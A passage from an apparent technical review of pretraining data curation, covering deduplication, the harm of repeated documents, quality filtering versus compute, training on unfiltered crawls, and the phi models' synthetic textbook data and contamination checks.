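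They used this pattern to put some of the repetition back, a step they call rehydration. Pages from the group sizes that the filters rejected least often appear ten times in the final data, those from group sizes with above-average rejection rates appear once, and the rest appear somewhere in between. Rehydration generally improved the models, even in languages where deduplication had done little or nothing. The number of copies therefore depends on the filters' measure of quality, which deduplication alone doesn't need.

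The number of copies also matters for repeated passages within documents. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 295 billion tokens from each of several versions of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational.

| Treatment | Tokens remaining | Average score on eight tests |
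|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then a varying number of copies | 905 billion | 52.90 |

MinHash removed 84 percent of the tokens and slightly lowered the score. Removing repeated passages within documents raised the score, but keeping exactly one copy did worse than letting the number vary. Wang and colleagues used a formula that keeps 3 copies of a 128-character passage that occurs 4 times, 10 copies if it occurs 33 times, and 1 copy if it occurs 500 times. For passages of 512 characters or more, the formula always keeps only one copy. They reasoned that a long passage with many copies is usually a website template, while a short one with few copies is more likely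 to be a quotation or an ordinary phrase. The differences in the table are small, and the 0.11-point gap between the adaptive rule and suffix arrays is too small to show that either is better.

Suffix arrays may do well here partly by accident. They take too much computing to run over a very large corpus at once, so developers usually split the corpus and search each part separately. If a passage appears only twice, the copies will probably land in different parts, and both survive because the program never compares them. When a passage appears five hundred times, many copies will often land in the same part, so the program removes most of them.

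He and colleagues keep every document but show the language model those with common wording less often. They measure how common the wording is with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous three. In their main experiment, the least common documents got about ten times the weight of the most common ones. On a web collection deduplicated only at the paragraph level, average accuracy on 12 tests was 36.8 percent without further treatment, 37.4 percent with MinHash and 38.6 percent with reweighting. On two collections that had already been deduplicated more strictly, reweighting reached the same perplexity with 26 to 39 percent fewer training steps.

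Giving more weight to unusual text seems to conflict with the FineWeb finding that pages without copies were often junk. A possible explanation is that the makers of all three collections had already filtered out much of the worst text.

### The damage from repetition

Deduplication matters more if repeated data are harmful than if they are just useless. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier results that seem to disagree. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated an entire corpus and found that up to about four epochs did almost no harm. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) repeated a small part of the data many times and found that held-out loss got worse, most of all at an intermediate number of repeats. They linked this to damage in induction heads, the parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

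The two results are compatible because repeating all the data equally leaves its proportions unchanged, whereas repeating only one part gives that part extra weight.

Chudnovsky and colleagues measured the damage from repeated documents in units of compute. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, taking 90 percent of the tokens from documents that appeared once and 10 percent from a smaller set of repeated documents. They varied how many times the repeated documents appeared. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so about 690 million came from repeated documents. These could range from 69 million tokens repeated 10 times to 69,000 tokens repeated 10,000 times.

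Repeating a few million tokens roughly 100 to 155 times did the most damage. With that much repetition, the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repeats on two thirds of the compute. If the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, they would have wasted only about 10 percent of the compute, so they must have done active harm. Across all the models, the worst repeat counts increased held-out loss by 1 to 4.2 percent. These small increases equal a large share of the compute because loss falls so slowly as training grows. The estimate that a third of the compute was lost depends on a curve fitted to only six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues are more confident that the damage peaks at intermediate repeat counts than about its exact size.

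They explain the peak with a simple linear regression that omits some of the inputs that affect the answer. The hidden inputs push each example's answer up or down by chance. Over many different examples these effects average out, but copies of one example all carry the same error, and the regression fits it as if it were a real pattern. With only a few copies, the effect is weak. If a very small set is repeated a huge number of times, the model can memorize it without using much of its capacity. Memorizing a medium-sized set takes up more capacity, and the set still has enough copies to distort what the model learns.

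The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to 155 at 344 million. Extending the fitted trend to 10 billion parameters gives about six, but that size is far outside the tested range, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the trend as an exact prediction for very large models.

These figures do not carry over directly to RL, where the prompt repeats but the model writes a different attempt each time.

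### Repeats that matter more to stronger models

Whether two documents are duplicates may also depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared documents by their gradients, the directions in which training on them pushes a model's parameters. They altered 1,000 English texts in several ways, including translating them into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, but in stronger models they were consistently more alike. Training on a translation is therefore more like repeating the original for a strong model than for a weak one.

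Larger data sets also contain more documents that are close in meaning. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbor in samples of different sizes. These distances shrink as any collection grows. They followed a power law up to about a million documents, but shrank much faster above 10 million. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the same departure from the power law came at about a tenth of the size, which suggests that synthetic text covers a narrower range of meanings.

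They combine the two findings in a formula for the effective number of documents:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents and K is the number of distinct meanings among them. The sensitivity, ρ, is the share of the differences between gradients, from 0 to 1, that comes from the documents' meaning rather than their wording. The translation experiment suggests that ρ rises as models improve.

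With 100 million documents and 10 million meanings, n/K is 10. At a sensitivity of 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, so the data are equivalent to 50 million independent documents. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the denominator is 10 and the data are equivalent to 10 million. The table also shows what happens if the developer doubles the number of documents or the number of meanings.

| Data set | Effective documents at sensitivity 0.1 | Effective documents at sensitivity 0.9 |
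|---|---|---|
| 100 million documents, 10 million meanings | 50 million | 10 million |
| 200 million documents, 10 million meanings | 67 million | 10.5 million |
| 100 million documents, 20 million meanings | 67 million | 18 million |

For the less sensitive model, more documents help as much as more meanings. For the more sensitive one, additional rewordings add almost nothing.

The sensitivities in these examples are illustrative, not measurements of particular models. The formula assumes that every meaning is equally common and that documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients, and neither assumption is quite true of web text. Nobody can count the meanings in a real corpus, but Kazdan and colleagues show how to estimate an effective number from the distances between embeddings.

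Their training experiments are less direct evidence than the gradients. They could only train models of up to 344 million parameters, which are too small to recognize duplicates in meaning, so they used exact copies as a stand-in and describe this as a worst case. They drew training data from pools of 100,000 to 100 million different documents. With the smaller pools, repetition did little apparent harm to small models, but the penalty rose quickly with model size. A developer who tests a repetitive data set on a small model could therefore see normal results and discover the problem only in the full training run.

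## Filtering the web, and why the best filter depends on compute

Removing duplicates leaves many advertisements, error messages and keyword lists that appear only once, so developers of language models also use quality filters, which are rules or classifiers for choosing which documents to keep. Developers discard most of the web text they collect and get better models from the rest, which suggests that quality matters more than quantity. In several recent studies, researchers have examined whether this would still be true with far more compute.

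"Quality" here mostly means resemblance to reference documents that somebody has chosen, which is a kind of relevance.

### From crawl to corpus

A typical pipeline extracts the text from each web page, applies heuristic rules, and then uses a classifier to rank the remaining pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran the standard steps on a random sample of Common Crawl and recorded how much text was left. They applied each of the first three filters in the table on its own, while the last two combine many steps.

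| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a language classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and several similar rules | 13% |
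| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

RefinedWeb uses rules to filter web data, and according to the title of the 2023 paper that introduced it, web data alone outperformed curated corpora. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu add a quality classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a classifier works. The developer picks a small reference set, takes an equal number of documents from the crawl, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores every crawled document from 0 to 1 on how much it looks like a reference document, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring share.

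The reference set for DCLM-Baseline combines answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five with OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic examples for training assistants. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu instead learned from a language model's ratings of web pages.

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues measured how much the DCLM classifier helps when compute is fixed. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens each, which takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). A model trained on RefinedWeb text averaged 63.3 percent on ten standard benchmarks, compared with 64.8 percent for a model trained on only the tenth of that text the classifier ranked highest. More than half of the gain came from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, where the score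 rose from 54.6 to 63.1 percent. Four of the ten scores fell slightly.

They also express such gains as compute multipliers, which they estimate from fits to many smaller models. A developer using all of the RefinedWeb text would need about 2.6 times as much compute, on average, to match the model trained on the classifier's selection. The multiplier was about 10 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but 1 for PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense.

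### What the classifier selects

If the classifier is as accurate as possible, its score for a document is

s = p_ref / (p_ref + p_crawl)

where p_ref is how common such documents are in the reference set and p_crawl is how common they are in the crawl. Suppose that explanations of chemistry make up 2 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the crawl, while news reports make up 10 percent of both. The chemistry explanations score 0.95 and the news reports 0.5. The filter prefers the chemistry, even though news is five times as common in the reference set.

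Nait Saada and colleagues found an odd consequence of this when they trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered more and more strictly. With most reference sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose as the filter became stricter. But the loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the reference sets, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

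They then split one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part, which looked most like ordinary web text. In effect, the filter also discards some of the reference set, and the part it scores highest happens to be closer to the benchmarks.

Filtered text can even be better than the reference text. In another experiment, a model trained on a reference set large enough to use without repeats scored 50.1 percent. A model trained on the 1 percent of the pool that a new classifier rated most similar to this set scored 53.8 percent. However, the large reference set was also filtered web text, so the experiment doesn't show that filtered text would beat the same amount of carefully written material.

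The classifier can also learn features that nobody intended. One reference set, OpenOrca, has shorter documents than the crawl, so the classifier gave short documents higher scores. This bias remained after one attempt to correct it and disappeared only when the researchers trained the classifier on crawled documents of similar length.

According to Mohri and colleagues, Leo Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) had already found that filtering too aggressively can hurt performance. Gao suspected this was due to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. While a loose filter removes pages that are bad by almost any standard, a strict one also removes reasonable pages, so its accidental biases, such as one toward short documents, have more influence on what remains.

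Mizrahi and colleagues give a clear example of Goodhart's law with BETR, a method that uses benchmark questions as the reference set for filtering web pages. A program ranks a sample of 10 million pages by similarity to each of more than 14,000 questions, then scores each page by its best rank for any question. A classifier learns to recognize the top-scoring tenth and then filters the whole pool. Mizrahi and colleagues took the reference questions from the benchmarks' training sets and kept the test questions for measurement.

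When BETR selected pages to target the ten standard benchmarks, the resulting model averaged 66.5 percent on them, compared with 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other benchmarks, the same model scored 44.2 percent and DCLM-Baseline 46.3. When BETR targeted those 39 instead, the model scored 46.4 percent on them and 65.0 on the original ten, almost the same as DCLM-Baseline on both. The two methods agreed on only about a third of the pages they selected, so there seems to be no single body of high-quality web text that every good filter finds.

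### Scarce compute and scarce data

Strict filters leave little text. Goyal and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers must consider their compute budget when curating data, because a developer with a large budget has to repeat a small clean set many times, and the model learns less from each repeat.

For example, suppose a pool holds 1 trillion tokens. The DCLM-Baseline filter would keep about 21 billion of them and the RefinedWeb rules about 130 billion. A developer training on 20 billion tokens could use the DCLM-Baseline set without repeating anything. A developer training on 2 trillion tokens would have to go through the DCLM-Baseline set about 95 times and the RefinedWeb set about 15 times, but through the whole pool only twice. Repetition does little harm up to about four epochs, and only the whole pool stays within that limit.

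Goyal and colleagues studied models that learn from images and captions, but developers of language models can face a similar shortage of filtered data. DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 20 trillion.

When compute is limited, repeating high-quality documents until they match the size of a more loosely filtered set can give better results than training on the looser set. Mohri and colleagues report this finding from Fang and colleagues (2025).

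RL developers may face a similar trade-off. A developer without enough compute to run all its tasks can be selective, but one with a lot of compute and few tasks has more reason to keep mediocre ones.

Mizrahi and colleagues found that larger budgets favor looser filters even without repetition. They trained models of several sizes on the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of Nemotron-CC, a web collection that includes some synthetic text, and fitted the best share to keep as

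F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens kept and C is the training compute in FLOP. The formula gives 4 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 22 percent at 10²³. On RefinedWeb text the exponent was only 0.14, and the best share at 10²³ FLOP was about 10 percent. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the share worth keeping by about 1.8 on one collection and 1.4 on the other.

If both formulas held indefinitely, a developer should keep all of Nemotron-CC at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but all of the RefinedWeb text only at about 10³⁰. The fits use models trained with less than 10²² FLOP, however, and Mizrahi and colleagues say that another kind of curve might fit better as the share approaches 100 percent. The trend also depends on the model growing with the compute. When they fixed model size at 6.6 billion parameters and trained for longer, the best share did not rise from 10 to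 30 percent at any budget below 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar comparison with ordinary quality classifiers and found that the best share of data to keep varied between compute budgets, but with no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suggest that the two studies disagree because Mizrahi and colleagues relied on extrapolation. The range of compute may also explain some of the difference. The largest training run that Nait Saada and colleagues list, with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the strictest filter, which kept 3 percent, was usually best below 10²¹ FLOP, so the best filter might change little in this range.

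Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, provide broader evidence that rankings change with scale. They made 23 versions of Common Crawl text by filtering, deduplicating or rewriting it, and trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. No version was best at every scale, and the best choice also depended on whether compute, data or model size was the limiting resource.

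The rankings change because filtering alters both the constant and the exponent of the scaling law, whereas the formula Subramanyam and colleagues proposed assumes a fixed exponent. Across the 23 data sets, a better exponent tended to come with a worse constant. In an invented example, the part of the loss due to limited data is 100 / D^0.15 with one filter and 300 / D^0.19 with another, where D is the number of training tokens. At 100 billion tokens the first filter is better, at 2.24 against 2.44. At 10 trillion tokens the second is better, at 1.02 against 1.12, so a developer who tested only at the smaller scale would choose the wrong filter for the larger one.

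Ardalani and colleagues also tested a filter based on PageRank, which rates web pages by the links that point to them. Highly ranked pages provided better text than low-ranked ones, but keeping only the highly ranked pages did not beat using everything. Pages missing from the ranking did better, probably because they were more recent. Like the other studies, this one relies on fitted curves for very large models, since even training an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes only about 10²² FLOP.

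### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case of using no filter. To find how good a model each data set could produce with unlimited compute, they varied model size and training length and looked for the lowest loss. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl, collected before 2023, and compared it with five filtered versions of the same sample, using the filters in the table above. Models across the study ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

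They measured the average loss on three other collections: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and the synthetic Cosmopedia. All three are cleaner than the raw crawl, so the test did not favor models that had learned to predict junk.

The smallest model did worse on the unfiltered pool than on four of the five filtered sets, and more training seemed unlikely to change this. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered set, and larger models reached this point sooner. The lowest loss in the comparison was 3.37 nats per token, from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. Results on three easy benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

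The DCLM-Baseline filter left only about 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model of this size. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. With enough training, large models still did better with the whole pool than with the filtered text.

Filters kept their advantage through more training when the pool was larger. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch on the 670-million-token pool to beat its best result from RefinedWeb text, about three epochs on a pool of 2 billion tokens, and about ten on a pool of 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger therefore required about 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model could not match RefinedWeb on the largest pool.

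Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to all 240 trillion tokens in two ways, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four epochs. Both times, they estimated that the unfiltered crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pretraining runs, which they put near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They also cite a forecast of runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would still be ten times too small.

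The two methods give similar compute estimates but imply very different models. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so at 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for about 42 passes through the crawl. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both estimates extend results from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger, and each fitted line has only one point for each model size. The lines fit these points very closely, but they are weak evidence about a scale this much larger. They also cover only RefinedWeb, so the crossover points could be different for stricter filters or BETR.

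The result is compatible with Mizrahi and colleagues' finding that filtering saves compute. Their "unfiltered" pools had already been cleaned, and RefinedWeb's rules alone remove about 87 percent of the raw crawl. They also assumed an unlimited supply of text, whereas Mohri and colleagues fixed the supply and increased compute. A developer should filter when it has more text than it can train on, and filter less when it runs short.

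### Deliberate junk

Mohri and colleagues also tested adding junk to the pool. In one test, they made up 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. In another, they took extra pages from the crawl and shuffled the order of the words on each page. The pool then held up to eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

Both kinds of junk harmed the 15-million-parameter model. The harm from random words shrank as models grew, and a small amount helped slightly, perhaps by making the model less prone to overfitting. Shuffled pages helped more. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled text than without it at every amount except the largest. Mohri and colleagues expect that the model given the largest amount would also have caught up if trained for longer.

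Shuffled pages still contain some information. From a scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris", a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear together. The extra text also reduces repetition. After 11 billion tokens, the model trained on the original pool had gone through its data about 16 times, compared with between five and six times for a model trained on a mixture with twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

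The shuffled text did harm predictions of a document's first word, because at that point the model has no evidence of whether the document is shuffled. After a few words, a large enough model can detect the shuffled text and treat it separately.

Mohri and colleagues illustrate the role of model size with a simple linear model that can learn only a limited number of independent patterns. Suppose the data contain two useful patterns and one junk pattern. Failing to learn the useful ones would add 5 and 1 to the training error, and failing to learn the junk would add 3. A model with room for three patterns learns them all. A model with room for only two learns the first useful pattern and the junk, because missing the second useful pattern adds the least error.

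The experiments covered only dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token. Mohri and colleagues warn that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may be less stable and need more carefully chosen data. They did not test changing the data mix during training, or what happens after pretraining. Small samples contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl, and a crawl from before 2023 contains little AI-generated text. Adding synthetic text might raise the compute needed for the crossover. If low-quality text helps mainly by preventing overfitting, synthetic text might be the better choice. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to be important when compute is the limiting factor.

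### Irrelevant text and false text

None of the junk in these tests was false, because random letters and shuffled pages make no claims. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model will learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. That sentence teaches the model how to continue "The capital of France is", which will appear again when people use the model, whereas random letters mostly affect what it predicts after other random letters.

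They make this precise with a simplified model of prediction. The probability of an answer is the share of similar training examples that have that answer, with the most similar examples counting for most. Text that resembles nothing in the question has no effect. If a filter is applied to the data, the loss on the question falls by

−ln( p + (1 − p) × w / c )

where p is the probability of the correct answer before filtering, w is the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, and c is the share of correct ones that it keeps.

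If 60 percent of the relevant examples are correct, and a filter keeps half of the correct ones and a tenth of the wrong ones, the loss falls by 0.39 nats. If 98 percent are correct, even a perfect filter lowers the loss by only 0.02. A filter can also raise the loss. In the 60 percent case, the loss rises by 0.34 if the filter keeps 1 percent of the correct examples and 2 percent of the wrong ones. Very strict filters risk this because they may remove nearly all the text on a subject.

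The case for skipping the filter therefore depends on falsehoods being rare in the crawl. Mohri and colleagues checked this briefly by searching the crawl for pages related to questions from four MMLU subjects and asking a language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge them. Astronomy questions had an average of 2.03 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0. Supporting pages were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones in all four subjects. But the search worked best for questions with rare keywords, and popular misconceptions probably concern more familiar subjects.

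The theory in Subramanyam and colleagues also distinguishes random measurement noise from wrong labels. Doubling the variance of the measurement noise halves the value of each example, so twice as many examples make up for it. If half of all yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, the examples are useless, however many there are.

This distinction helps judge RL environments. Like a shuffled page, a task about a subject the model will never face uses compute but might still teach something. A verifier that rewards wrong attempts is closer to the sentence about Copenhagen. Neither filtering out irrelevant tasks nor using a classifier that compares task descriptions with good examples would find such a verifier.

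Toxic text does not fit well into either category, because an insult may be an accurate example of how some people write. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues argue that pretraining on such text gives a model a better internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behavior easier to remove in later training. On this view, a developer may want some examples of bad behavior in the pretraining data even if the finished model should never imitate them.

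## Textbook-quality corpora and the phi models

A developer who can't find enough good text can have a language model write it. Microsoft Research did this for phi, a series of small language models that began in June 2023. Those who favor quality over quantity can cite the first model, phi-1, which outscored much larger models on coding tests after training on a data set less than 1 percent the size of theirs.

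"Quality" here means educational value, or how much a piece of code would teach a beginner. This is close to informativeness, but relevance matters at least as much.

### Building phi-1

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out to train a model that writes short Python functions from a description. They read samples of public code and found much of it hard to learn from. Many files made no sense without other files, some only set constants or laid out buttons, and the interesting logic was often buried in long, poorly documented functions.

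Gunasekar and colleagues began with more than 35 million files of Python code and programming answers, containing over 35 billion tokens. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of these files for their value to a student learning basic coding. Rating everything this way would have been expensive, at around $1 million for 26 billion tokens, according to slides from a NeurIPS talk. Instead, they computed an embedding of each file with CodeGen, an existing code model, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict GPT-4's ratings from the embeddings. They used this classifier to filter the whole pool and kept about 6 billion tokens. The same approach was later applied to ordinary web pages to create FineWeb-Edu.

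GPT-3.5 wrote the rest of the data: just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to produce the same lessons with small changes. To avoid this, the researchers specified a different topic and audience for each textbook and restricted the function names in the exercises. In one exercise, the student completes a function that lists the letters a player has yet to guess in a word game.

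The finished model has 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained it for about eight epochs on the filtered code and the textbooks, just over 50 billion tokens in total, and then on the exercises. Training took about four days on eight graphics processors. The table shows how each part of the data affected the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For each problem, the model reads the description of a function and has one attempt at writing code that passes the tests. The researchers also trained a version with 350 million parameters.

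| Training data | 350 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% | |
| Filtered code | 17.7% | |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% | 29% |
| The same, then exercises | 45% | 50.6% |

The small model solved 9 more of the 164 problems when trained on filtered code than when trained on unfiltered code, even though the unfiltered run was more than twice as long. Adding the textbooks raised the total by 4 problems, and adding the exercises raised it by about 41, although the exercises made up less than 3 percent of the tokens in the data set.

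StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6 percent, or 40.8 percent with a special prompt. Phi-1 did slightly better than GPT-3.5, whose published score was 47 percent.

### Exercises that resemble the test

Like a HumanEval problem, each exercise describes a function for the model to complete, so some of the jump from 29 to 50.6 percent may come from practice with the format. Gunasekar and colleagues give examples suggesting that the fine-tuning did more than teach the format. After training on the exercises, phi-1 was better at writing small games and windowed programs with software libraries that the exercises did not use.

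A more serious worry is that GPT-3.5 had written exercises very similar to the HumanEval test problems. A search for shared runs of 13 words found four matches, all false alarms, but it would miss exercises that had the same solution as a test problem and different wording. The researchers therefore compared the code itself, using embeddings and the structure of each program. They removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem and retrained phi-1 on the rest. Under their loosest definition of resemblance, they removed 354,000 of about 880,000 exercises.

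The table gives the number of problems each model solved under that definition. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts.

| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without similar exercises | StarCoder with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a similar exercise in the original set | 116 | 69 | 61 | 53 |
| Without one | 48 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| All | 164 | 83 | 74 | 68 |

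Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance, because the retrained model still beats StarCoder overall. This result rules out the simplest form of the objection, that phi-1 had merely memorized near-copies of the answers. But on the 48 problems that had no similar exercise, neither version of phi-1 did better than StarCoder. Of the 93 problems that had no similar exercise under the strictest definition of resemblance, phi-1 solved 25, the retrained model 30 and StarCoder 27. Phi-1's advantage is therefore confined to the kinds of problems that its exercises covered.

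As a further check, a separate team that had not seen the exercises wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the models' solutions. Phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51, whereas phi-1 had led by 17 points on HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score on the new problems as significantly higher, but a one-point difference on 50 problems does not support that claim.

Matching StarCoder is still impressive for a model with less than a tenth of the parameters. Training phi-1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while StarCoder took about 9 × 10²², roughly 230 times as much. The experiment suggests that good data allowed a small model to equal a large one on simple Python functions in general, and to beat it on the types of function in the exercises.

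A buyer of RL environments can run a similar check. If training on a supplier's tasks raises a model's score on a benchmark, the buyer can separate the benchmark problems that closely resemble one of those tasks from the ones that don't, and compare the improvement in the two groups.

### From 7 billion tokens to 10 trillion

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method from code to common sense and general knowledge in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They chose 20,000 topics and had a language model write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on them, with samples of web text in the prompts for variety. Adding phi-1's data brought the set to about 30 billion tokens. They trained phi-1.5, a model the same size as phi-1, on 150 billion tokens, so training also went through the data several times.

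They trained two more models of the same size for comparison, one on filtered web text and code alone and one on a mixture of the web and synthetic data.

| Test | Web data only | phi-1.5 (mostly synthetic) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
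| GSM8K (grade school arithmetic) | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |

The synthetic text helped a great deal with arithmetic, and substantially with common sense and coding. It made no difference on HellaSwag, which Li, Bubeck and colleagues suspect depends more on memorized knowledge. The model trained on the mixture did best on all five tests, but it was trained on 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5, so the web data may not explain all of the improvement.

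*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, December 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters that trained on about 10 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times as many as phi-1. These came from sources containing about 3.3 trillion unique tokens, compared with 7 billion for phi-1. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that training took 21 days on 1,920 processors. That is over a thousand times as many processor-hours as phi-1 took, and the processors were faster.

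Synthetic text made up 40 percent of phi-4's training tokens, and the model went through it almost 14 times. Filtered web pages and direct rewrites of web pages each provided 15 percent, code 20 percent, and books, academic papers and similar material the remaining 10. Abdin and colleagues still describe the recipe as centered on data quality, and an experiment on smaller models gives them some support. Training on 12 epochs of synthetic text gave a better MMLU score than training on four epochs and using fresh web pages for the remaining tokens. But phi-4 also had a great deal of data, so quality was no longer replacing quantity.

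The team chose questions for the synthetic data much as RL tasks are chosen. They collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. They dropped a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, or as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were completely inconsistent. Tasks at either extreme are also useless for training with GRPO.

The series continued in March 2026 with Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) present in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* as a compact model for images, science and mathematics. The model combines an image encoder with Phi-4 Reasoning, an earlier model in the series, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026). Microsoft's web page *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision handling everyday vision-language tasks* gives phi-4's training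 data as 400 billion tokens, about one twenty-fifth of the figure in the phi-4 report. The 400 billion matches the report's figure for synthetic text before repetition. Anyone comparing data sets by size should check whether a figure covers all the data and whether it counts repeats.

### Results on fresh tests

Phi-1.5 and its successors scored so well on GSM8K that some people suspected they had seen the test problems in training. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) investigated this for many models by paying people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same style and difficulty. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones, so greater difficulty was unlikely to be the reason if a model did clearly worse on the new problems.

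The phi models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k at almost every size and version, as did the Mistral family. The most advanced models of the time showed little or no difference between the two tests. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored about 6 points lower on GSM1k but solved roughly half of the new problems, a similar share to Llama 2 70B, which is about 25 times its size. Phi-2's GSM8k score overstated its ability, but the model could clearly do arithmetic it had not seen before.

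Leaked test questions are only one possible cause of the gap between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K questions, which should be higher if the model was trained on them. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was weak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit by collecting training data similar to a benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. The first could easily happen when developers generate exercises for a particular purpose, although Zhang and colleagues don't show that it happened with phi.

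Abdin and colleagues responded to this kind of criticism with phi-4. They improved their removal of test questions from the training data and tested the finished model on the November 2024 rounds of the AMC, a mathematics competition for American students. These rounds took place after they had collected their data. Phi-4 scored higher than much larger models, which is good evidence that its ability in competition mathematics is real, but the result does not show the same for the earlier phi models.

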